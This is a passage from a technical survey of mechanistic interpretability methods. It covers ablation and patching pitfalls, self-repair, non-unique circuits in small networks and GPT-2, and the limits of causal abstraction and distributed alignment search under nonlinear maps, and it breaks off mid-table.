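The network with two identical internal copies of its input, introduced earlier, shows why. Write it as

h1 = x, h2 = x, and y = 1 when h1 + h2 ≥ 1 (otherwise y = 0)

where x is 0 or 1. The possible tests are:

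| Input | Intervention | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | None | 1 |
| x = 1 | Set h1 to 0 | 1 |
| x = 1 | Set h2 to 0 | 1 |
| x = 1 | Set both to 0 | 0 |
| x = 0 | None | 0 |
| x = 0 | Set h1 to 1 | 1 |
| x = 0 | Set h2 to 1 | 1 |

If either of two units is sufficient to produce an output, removing one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the output. A search that ablates each unit alone, restoring it before testing the next, would miss both. A search that removes units one at a time and keeps every harmless removal would discard whichever of the two it tested first, then return the other as the whole circuit.

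Single restorations find both units here, but they fail when units must work together. Suppose four units, h1 to h4, each copy x, and y = 1 when h1 and h2 are both 1 or when h3 and h4 are both 1. With x = 1, removing any one unit leaves the other pair intact. With x = 0, restoring any one unit leaves its pair incomplete. So none of the eight single-unit tests changes y. Restoring each of the six possible pairs with x = 0 reveals the structure, because y becomes 1 when h1 and h2 or h3 and h4 are restored together and stays 0 for the other four pairs.

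Testing pairs of units is not always enough. If three units are copies of x and any one of them can produce the output, removing two leaves the output unchanged. Ruling out every such arrangement requires testing all subsets. Each of n units is either removed or left alone, so there are 2^n combinations, and each must be run on every input. Mueller and colleagues note that this is possible in principle for neurons. Testing all subsets takes about 67 million runs per sentence for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, and more than 10^43 for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small.

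Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit were complete, the two should still perform similarly. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps in performance. But a search for sets of heads that maximized the gap found some with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit is therefore incomplete, which the simpler tests did not reveal.

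Some evidence suggests that a limited number of joint interventions can help. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built networks with known relations between units and fitted a model to predict the results of removing units. Raising the number of pairwise interventions from 4 to 56 cut the error on untested interventions from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The method recovered redundant units well but did not reliably find units that complement each other, even in a network built to test this.

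### Self-repair

A related problem in trained networks is *self-repair*, in which other components change what they do after an ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover Heads from GPT-2 Small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, now had a substantial direct effect on the output.

Self-repair is not limited to this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of ablating individual heads in Pythia-1B on one million tokens of its training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the compensation was incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier result in which self-repair restored about 70% of the lost contribution. An ablation would then show only about 30% of the component's normal contribution, which may still be enough to detect an important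 component.

Part of the self-repair comes from components that stop suppressing the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which compensate differently from the backup heads. The term "backup" may therefore suggest more design than there is, since a network can recover some performance without a spare copy of the missing part.

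Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much the effects of the two directions of patching differ in this circuit. Restoring Name Mover Head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, the largest effect of any head. Removing it from a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, the 12th-largest effect. In the two-unit network, the corresponding effects are 1 and 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference an *interaction effect* because it measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

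Restoration can also miss heads that matter. Removal ranks all nine heads that help detect the repeated name among the top 26, but restoration leaves out eight of them because their signal is useful only when other heads are also processing the clean sentence.

The discrepancy is small when the two prompts are similar. On a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 Small had a correlation of 0.996. In GPT-2 Medium, on IOI sentences corrupted by substituting three new names, the correlation was only 0.15. Running the intervention in both directions is a useful check, but agreement between them can't rule out the four-unit case above, where every single-unit effect is zero.

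Groups of heads interact too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 in the circuit. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is ablated, so no single score in a ranking can describe their contribution.

The same experiments complicate the original account of the backup heads. Some do become more useful after the Name Mover Heads are removed, such as head 10.2, whose effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. But of the four that most resemble Name Mover Heads, three have almost the same effect before and after the removal. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the two studies used different replacement values and Wang and colleagues looked at direct effects on the output. However, they show that a head's label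 can depend on the ablation used to find it.

### Pathways that patching opens

Ablations can hide a component that matters. Patching can also produce the expected behaviour through a component that normally plays no part in it. The risk is greatest when researchers patch a single direction in activation space to isolate one feature. If h is the activation to be changed, h′ is the activation from the other run and v is a direction of length 1, the patch is

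h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

This replaces the reading along v and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem using a network with three hidden units, (a, b, c) = (x, 0, x), and output y = 2b + c. The output equals x, and the signal passes through c, while a has no connection to the output. Unit b is dormant, meaning it is zero on every input but would affect the output if it changed.

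Suppose a run with x = 1 has hidden state (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 1), and we patch in activations from a run with x = 5. Patching c alone gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, even though c is unchanged. The runs differ along v only because a differs, but the patch spreads that difference over a and b, and b changes the output. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that v carries the network's copy of x.

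Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the IOI task. The S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Mover Heads a signal about which position holds the repeated name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find the direction in this block's activations that best switched the model's preference to the other name when patched. Patching that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the block's entire activation increased the logit difference by 8%, the opposite of the intended effect.

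The block has 3,072 hidden values but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space cannot affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same step lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average. They concluded that the residual-stream direction represents the position signal and that the MLP direction mostly activates a dormant pathway.

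Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may also have a disconnected part. Their example is the toy network's unit c, which everyone accepts as the genuine route. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output ignores, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the genuine route.

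That calculation keeps the second part at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the second part to that length gives an output of 5, so the genuine route passes. But the suspicious direction also passes, because the output in this network responds to only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and both candidates have the same connected part once rescaled. The toy network therefore neither refutes nor supports the test. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer can make the suspicious direction look like the genuine one, but they argue that this is less of a concern in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

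Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they report about 85% in their own work on another model. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by almost half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

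Both sides reject the MLP direction as the model's own representation of name position, Makelov and colleagues because of how it produces its effect and Wu and colleagues because the effect is too weak. The first reason is more useful in general, since the direction in the toy network has a perfect effect and would pass any test of the effect's strength. The best evidence against the MLP direction is that patching the whole block does not have the same effect. Checking this takes one more run per pair of prompts.

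## How many different mechanisms pass the same tests?

A search for a circuit usually stops once it finds one that passes the test. To count the others that would pass, researchers need a network small enough that they can test every candidate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, does this for networks that compute logic gates.

### Every explanation of one small network

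Méloux and colleagues' main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR perfectly. They looked for explanations in two ways.

They first enumerated circuits, ran each one as a separate network with every other neuron and connection removed, and kept the 85 that made no errors. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, working layer by layer. A threshold divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and a gate is acceptable if it produces those values from the neurons that feed into it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 acceptable interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

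The other search started with two algorithms for XOR and tried to map their intermediate steps to locations in the network. A mapping is perfect if copying in activations from another input at those locations always produces the output the algorithm predicts, giving an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. The search found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm, where "minimal" excludes any mapping that another already covers. Together, the two searches produced 45,702 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

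A second XOR network in the same paper shows where some of these explanations come from. One of its circuits has 24 interpretations. In half of them, one first-layer neuron computes "not both inputs are 1" and another computes "neither input is 1". Both feed into a neuron in the next layer, whose meaning depends on the threshold:

| Inputs | Not both | Neither | Next neuron, threshold 0.777 | Next neuron, threshold 0.987 |
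|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron has three distinct activation levels, so any binary variable has to merge two of them. With the lower threshold, the variable repeats "not both", and with the higher one it already computes XOR.

Even with the threshold fixed at 0.777, the gate is ambiguous. The neuron could compute "not both OR neither", or it could copy "not both" and ignore the other neuron. These gates differ only when "not both" is 0 and "neither" is 1, which no input can produce. As with "A or B" and "A and B" in the earlier toy network, only an intervention could tell them apart, but the interpretation search used only activations from ordinary inputs. Some of the 45,543 interpretations would therefore probably fail a stronger test.

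Other explanations are near-duplicates. In the second network, four of 56 possible XOR formulas had perfect mappings. Two of the four were

NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B)
NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B))

which are the same formula rewritten, mapped to the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. On the other hand, the interpretation search assigned each gate to a single neuron, so it missed any gate spread over several. The totals are better evidence that the tests leave many explanations standing than a count of distinct mechanisms.

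### What changes the count

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

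In contrast, training networks of a fixed size to compute more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Adding more gates after that did not change the number significantly. One possible reason is that a network computing more gates has fewer spare neurons for each one.

Adding noise to the training inputs still left many explanations. It reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

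*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) also examines small networks trained on logic tasks and finds that wider layers produce more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on large weights, were only weakly correlated with uniqueness. Simpler tasks led networks to use a single causal pathway, but with more redundant circuits. Both can be true because a circuit can contain the pathway plus any selection of idle components. The added redundancy also fits the finding that networks with less to do have more explanations.

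Listing every circuit is impossible in larger networks, but counterexamples to uniqueness are still easy to find. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, apart from the output layer. They found 3,209 circuits that worked. Any working circuit for the earlier layers could be joined to any of these, so the full network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

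Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. Sparsity does not distinguish between interpretations of the same circuit, and the circuit with 24 interpretations was among the 12 sparsest of the 59 in its network. The researchers also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Preferring small circuits may be convenient, but the network was not necessarily trained to use as few neurons as possible.

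A two-input gate in these experiments has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a circuit needs to get only four answers right. A language model has to handle far more varied inputs, which could rule out many more candidates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

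### Neuron groups in language models

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applies exhaustive testing to pretrained models by limiting it to small groups of neurons. A demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, motivated the work. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz asked how much of a similar group is necessary in smaller models, but did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. A group of 12 neurons has 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

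The main experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

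The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that flipped an answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the same answer in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

This does not necessarily mean the model has two mechanisms. Suppose it prefers "Scar" by slightly less than 3 logits, and each of six neurons can shift the balance by 1 logit. Any three neurons can then flip the answer, so the six can be split into two successful groups. If the preference is slightly less than 4 logits, each neuron still has the same effect, but a successful group needs four neurons, so any two such groups must overlap.

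The data look much like this. The effect of a subset was roughly proportional to the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model's initial preference was weak, existing in 13 of 15 cases with a preference below 4 logits but only 4 of 13 cases with a preference above 4. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast needs replication.

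In another experiment, neurons seemed important but may have carried no information about the question. Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two possible capitals and selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, compared with about 0% for random neurons. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing.

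This happened because these activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around values with a median size of 2.53. Zeroing them removed a constant that later layers rely on, which is a known risk of zero ablation, but there was no sign that it removed anything about Paris. Random neurons are therefore an insufficient control, and Yavuz recommends also replacing the activations with values from other questions.

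In that control, activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the preference for the correct answer on the two-step questions, by a median of 85% to 92%. Part of the original effect therefore seems to come from disrupting "Scar", whether or not the new activations represent "Simba".

The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model in the main experiment and no model above 1.7 billion parameters. It intervened only at the last word of the prompt. It chose neurons mainly for their individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Any claim that a subset is unique applies only to the 12 neurons tested, since the rest of the model might contain alternatives.

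### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched the whole of GPT-2 for alternative circuits for the IOI task. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit chose the correct name every time when all connections outside it were set to zero. Twenty searches of this kind found circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 connections appeared in all 20.

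They explain this by the large number of subsets in a large network. If each connection adds a small amount to the final score, many subsets will have nearly the same total. The totals don't need to match exactly, because any score on the right side of zero gives the correct answer. Chen and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist if the contributions add up approximately linearly.

They also conclude that these alternative mechanisms are all active when the model runs normally, but the evidence for this seems weaker. Their smallest circuit has three connections, from the input to the first MLP block, then to attention head 10.7, then to the output. It chooses the correct name 86.7% of the time. But head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the correct answer less likely in the intact model.

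The three-connection circuit gives this head no information about where to attend, so the head probably attends to every word equally and suppresses each name in proportion to how often it appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" scores higher. If this is right, how the circuit solves the task is weak evidence of how GPT-2 normally solves it.

Stricter requirements can also make circuits more alike. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to favour the correct name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

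In some cases, a demanding test and a limit on size leave only one candidate. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) copied the outputs of attention heads from one prompt into the model's run on another prompt with a different answer. A set of heads passed if this made the model prefer the first prompt's answer in more than 90% of 2,048 prompt pairs. They tested five models with the GPT-2 Small architecture that differed only in random seed. In each model, no single head passed, and exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads did.

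The original GPT-2 Small needed three heads, although all six models were almost equally accurate on the task, so the size of the circuit can't be inferred from accuracy. The size also depends on the threshold, since some of the other five models needed three heads when He and colleagues raised it to 95%. Even a unique pair of heads would show only where the answer passes through, not how the model computes it.

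Conversely, circuits that look different may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a repeated sequence. They extracted 75 circuits, varying only how common the words were. Circuits found with rare words had different connections from those found with common words, but each kind generally worked on the other's words too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

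Repeated searches on equally common words also produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search samples from an equivalence class of circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two rules. However, they compared connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences between features inside a component.

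### Does uniqueness matter?

One response is that explanations are tools. If a circuit predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, the existence of 84 others is no objection to using it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this position legitimate, provided that researchers say what an explanation is for.

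The opposing view is that incompatible explanations cannot all count as understanding. People routinely accept several explanations of one event when these answer different questions or give different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues held the question and the level of detail fixed, so the explanations they found cannot be reconciled in this way. Someone who accepts both that a neuron has already computed XOR and that it only repeats "not both" does not know what the neuron represents.

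Prediction and control do not resolve the question, because the answer depends on which predictions and interventions someone cares about. The two gates that fit the neuron at the lower threshold agree on every ordinary input but disagree when someone forces the earlier neurons into an unusual state. The difference therefore matters to someone who plans to edit those neurons, but not to someone who only wants to predict the output on ordinary inputs.

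Uniqueness also matters when other people have to rely on the explanation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts would file the same account. Mahale ran circuit searches for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. Mahale then used a fixed procedure to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers were responsible for the computation and how widely it was spread.

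Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The statements named early layers as responsible 47.9% of the time and late layers 43.6% of the time. When circuit size was held fixed and left out of the statement, the statements still differed 27% of the time.

The circuits also differed in function. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The apparent conflict with Makou and colleagues' results may arise because they varied only the words and kept the search method fixed, whereas Mahale varied the method. About a third of Mahale's circuits also had only 10 connections. Mahale's study covers one model and one task, so the rate of disagreement could be quite different elsewhere. Still, an auditor who sees only one circuit cannot tell whether other reasonable settings would have produced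 one that contradicts it.

### When two interpretations count as the same

Some of the disagreement disappears if we stop counting harmless differences, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for whatever stays the same when the individual components change. They cite earlier work in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even though different components carried it out. The algorithm would then be the explanation, with the choice of heads a detail of one implementation.

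Counting different mechanisms requires a way to decide whether two algorithms are the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. They turn this definition into a test that compares two networks without requiring a description of either algorithm.

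The test creates variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once for each network, and scores 1 whenever the variant is at least as close. If s is the total score, then

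congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks use the same algorithm, each comparison should be a coin flip, so s is about n and congruity is near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-designed algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted duplicates, and each had 100 implementations. Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects similarities between different algorithms. On the IOI task, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

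The definition still depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. Every network with the same behaviour implements the one-step interpretation mentioned earlier, while only an exact copy implements an interpretation that includes every weight. Sun and Toneva argue that this dependence is unavoidable, so researchers have to choose a level of detail before asking whether two interpretations are equivalent.

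A more practical difficulty is that researchers need a circuit before they can run the test, because they use it to decide which components they can safely alter. When many circuits pass the usual checks, a component that one circuit leaves out may be essential to another. The variants, and possibly the test's result, then depend on which circuit the researchers happened to find.

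## Does matching a network to an algorithm show that it runs that algorithm?

Researchers can start with an algorithm and test whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would, rather than searching for a circuit and then interpreting it. If the two respond alike, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as the theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

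### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it works in two steps:

S = a + b
Y = S + c

To test this, a researcher takes two inputs, a *base* (1, 2, 3) and a *source* (4, 5, 7). The algorithm normally outputs 6 for the base and 16 for the source. In the base run, S is 3. An *interchange intervention* replaces it with S's value from the source run, 9, which changes the base output to 9 + 3 = 12.

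The researcher then makes the matching change in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold S from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12. This is activation patching with a prediction of the exact output. An algorithm that first adds b and c would instead output 13, because replacing its partial sum gives 1 + 12.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

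IIA = (pairs where the outputs match) / (pairs tested)

The formal definition of causal abstraction is stricter. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a version that divides the network's variables into non-overlapping blocks, one for each variable in the algorithm and one for everything unused. For each of the algorithm's variables, a function translates the activations in its block into a value of that variable. The algorithm is a *constructive causal abstraction* of the network if changing a block and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm's variable.

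In practice, researchers test only values that some input produces, and they usually compare only the final outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA therefore reflects the algorithm's variables and causal graph only through their effect on the output. A single average may also hide failures on particular kinds of input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tries to find these failures by splitting the inputs into groups.

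### Distributed alignment search

Copying neurons works only if the network keeps S in neurons of its own. Suppose it mixes S and c across two neurons, as in the earlier example of two features in two neurons:

h1 = (S − c)/√2, h2 = (S + c)/√2, and y = √2·h2

Copying h1 from the source leaves the output at 6, and copying h2 changes it to 16. Neither gives 12, although the layer contains S exactly. The researcher has to change coordinates first, to (h1 + h2)/√2, which equals S, and (h2 − h1)/√2, which equals c. Copying S from the source and keeping c gives S = 9 and c = 3. Converting back to neurons gives h2 = 12/√2, and the output is 12.

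*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and three co-authors introduced, finds such coordinates by training. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy. The method then learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the activation space without changing any lengths or angles. For each pair of inputs, it

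1. computes the rotated activations R·h_base and R·h_source;
2. replaces the first k coordinates of the base's with the source's and leaves the rest alone;
3. multiplies by the inverse of R to return to the original neurons, and runs the remaining layers.

The loss is

L = −Σ log p(y* | base input, swapped activation)

where y* is the output that the algorithm gives under the same swap. The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to the algorithm's answers. Gradient descent adjusts R and leaves the network's own weights frozen. Finally, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that were not used in training.

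*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS doesn't choose k, so researchers try several values by hand. It takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. But training selects the learned map R to make the outputs match. Held-out pairs show that this match extends to new data, but they don't show whether the network or R is responsible for it.

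### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

R is one example of an *alignment map*, an invertible function that translates activations into coordinates where the algorithm's variables are supposed to be separate. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

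- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with strings of text or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output, with no ties.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unused neuron in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

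The second assumption removes the test's power. The two-neuron layer above violates that assumption because it stores a + b but not a and b separately. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same activations, so the network must produce the same output for both after any given swap. The algorithm that first adds b and c instead outputs 13 for the first input and 14 for the second when its partial sum is replaced with 12. So no alignment map for this layer could make that algorithm pass.

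If the layer gives each input a distinct activation, the proof can map every activation to new coordinates, each of which alone identifies the input. Such coordinates exist because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not. After a swap, some coordinates identify the base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and the others identify the source input, such as (4, 5, 7). No ordinary run produces this combination, because all of its coordinates identify the same input.

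The map can translate this new combination into any activation that is not already taken. If the proposed algorithm predicts 12, we can pick an activation from which the later layers output 12, and if a rival algorithm predicts 13, we can build a different map using an activation that leads to 13. A suitable activation is always available. The third assumption guarantees at least one, and because the network is continuous, there are uncountably many other suitable activations around it. Ordinary runs and earlier choices use up only countably many of them.

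In effect, the map is a lookup table that reads both inputs, works out the algorithm's output and picks an activation that makes the network produce it. The network only stores the inputs and turns the chosen activation into an output. Real networks may satisfy the assumptions only approximately, but the second one is plausible. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random real-valued weights keep all inputs distinct with probability 1, if computer rounding is ignored.

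### Experiments with more and more flexible maps

A lookup table for infinitely many inputs is not something anyone could train, so Sutter and colleagues tested what happens with maps that people can train. They compared three kinds:

- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks which ones to swap. This assumes that each variable has its own neurons.
- The linear map is the orthogonal matrix of standard DAS.
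- The nonlinear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network whose computation can be run exactly backwards. Making it wider or deeper makes it more flexible.

Their main task was hierarchical equality. The input is four items, each a list of four random numbers. The answer is true if the first two items are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. For example, (A, A, B, B) is true, (A, A, B, C) is false, and (A, B, C, D) is true because neither pair is equal. They trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons to over 99% accuracy.

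One candidate algorithm computes both comparisons and then compares the results. Another computes only the left comparison as a separate step. With linear maps, the IIA of both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence about where the network stores the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, this evidence disappeared because IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA above 80% in the best of five attempts.

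The results for language models were more extreme. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. In "Mary and John … John gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name. If the source sentence has the order ABAB, swapping in its value for the variable should change the answer to the second name, "John".

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, swapping half of the map's coordinates at the middle layer. Nonlinear maps gave perfect alignment for randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but nonlinear maps could still align them after training, although less accurately. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. If a model that can't identify the indirect object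 gives the algorithm's answers after a swap, the map must be supplying a computation that the model lacks.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached it only later in training. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

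### The restriction is part of the evidence

A further experiment provides a check against a known answer. Let p, q and r each be the result of comparing two items. The distributive law says that

(p and q) or (q and r) = q and (p or r)

so a network could compute either side. The left side has the internal variables "p and q" and "q and r", and the right side has q and "p or r". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the variables of the left side in its second layer, and another to store those of the right side. They then tested both algorithms on each.

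| Network trained to use | Linear map, correct algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Nonlinear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | about 1 | about 0.75 | about 1 |
| q and (p or r) | about 1 | about 0.65 | about 1 |

The test identified the right algorithm both times when the map was linear, but could not distinguish the algorithms when it was nonlinear. This is good evidence that restricting the map to be linear makes the test informative. However, these networks were an easy case, because training had placed each variable in its own set of neurons and so guaranteed that the linear map's assumption would hold.

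For an ordinary network, nobody knows this in advance. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces. In DAS, this hypothesis excludes most of the coordinate systems that would otherwise fit, as linear mixing does in the theorems on hidden causes. It is therefore a structural constraint, although researchers using DAS may think of their method as purely interventional. A high IIA shows that some map of the permitted kind makes the network respond as the algorithm does. The test rests on the assumption that this kind of map matches how the network encodes its variables, and whether the network runs the algorithm depends on whether that assumption is true.

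A linear map may also miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, so a low IIA does not show that the variable is absent. Removing the linear restriction does not solve the problem, because unrestricted maps will find any variable researchers look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Learnability and generalisation

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. This objection has some experimental support. A third algorithm for hierarchical equality keeps the first item unchanged as its internal variable and makes all its comparisons in the last step. For this algorithm, even the nonlinear map's IIA in the trained network stayed around 50%, which is chance if the two answers are equally common.

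Sutter and colleagues investigated why. No two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations, so the activations contained enough information to tell the inputs apart. A nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 examples fitted them with an IIA above 99%, but a map trained on 1.28 million examples could not get above 55% even on its own training data. They attribute this to the map having too little capacity to memorise that many examples.

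The distances between activations suggest why so much memorising was necessary. In the third layer, the smallest distance between activations was about 45 times as large for inputs with different comparison results as for inputs with the same results. The trained network had discarded almost all the details of each item once it had made the comparisons. The fit of a nonlinear map of limited size therefore depends on what the network has learned, though less reliably than the fit of a linear one.

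Testing on new kinds of input also makes a difference. In the main language-model experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, but the names did. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with separate sets of names:

| Model | Names in the test | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
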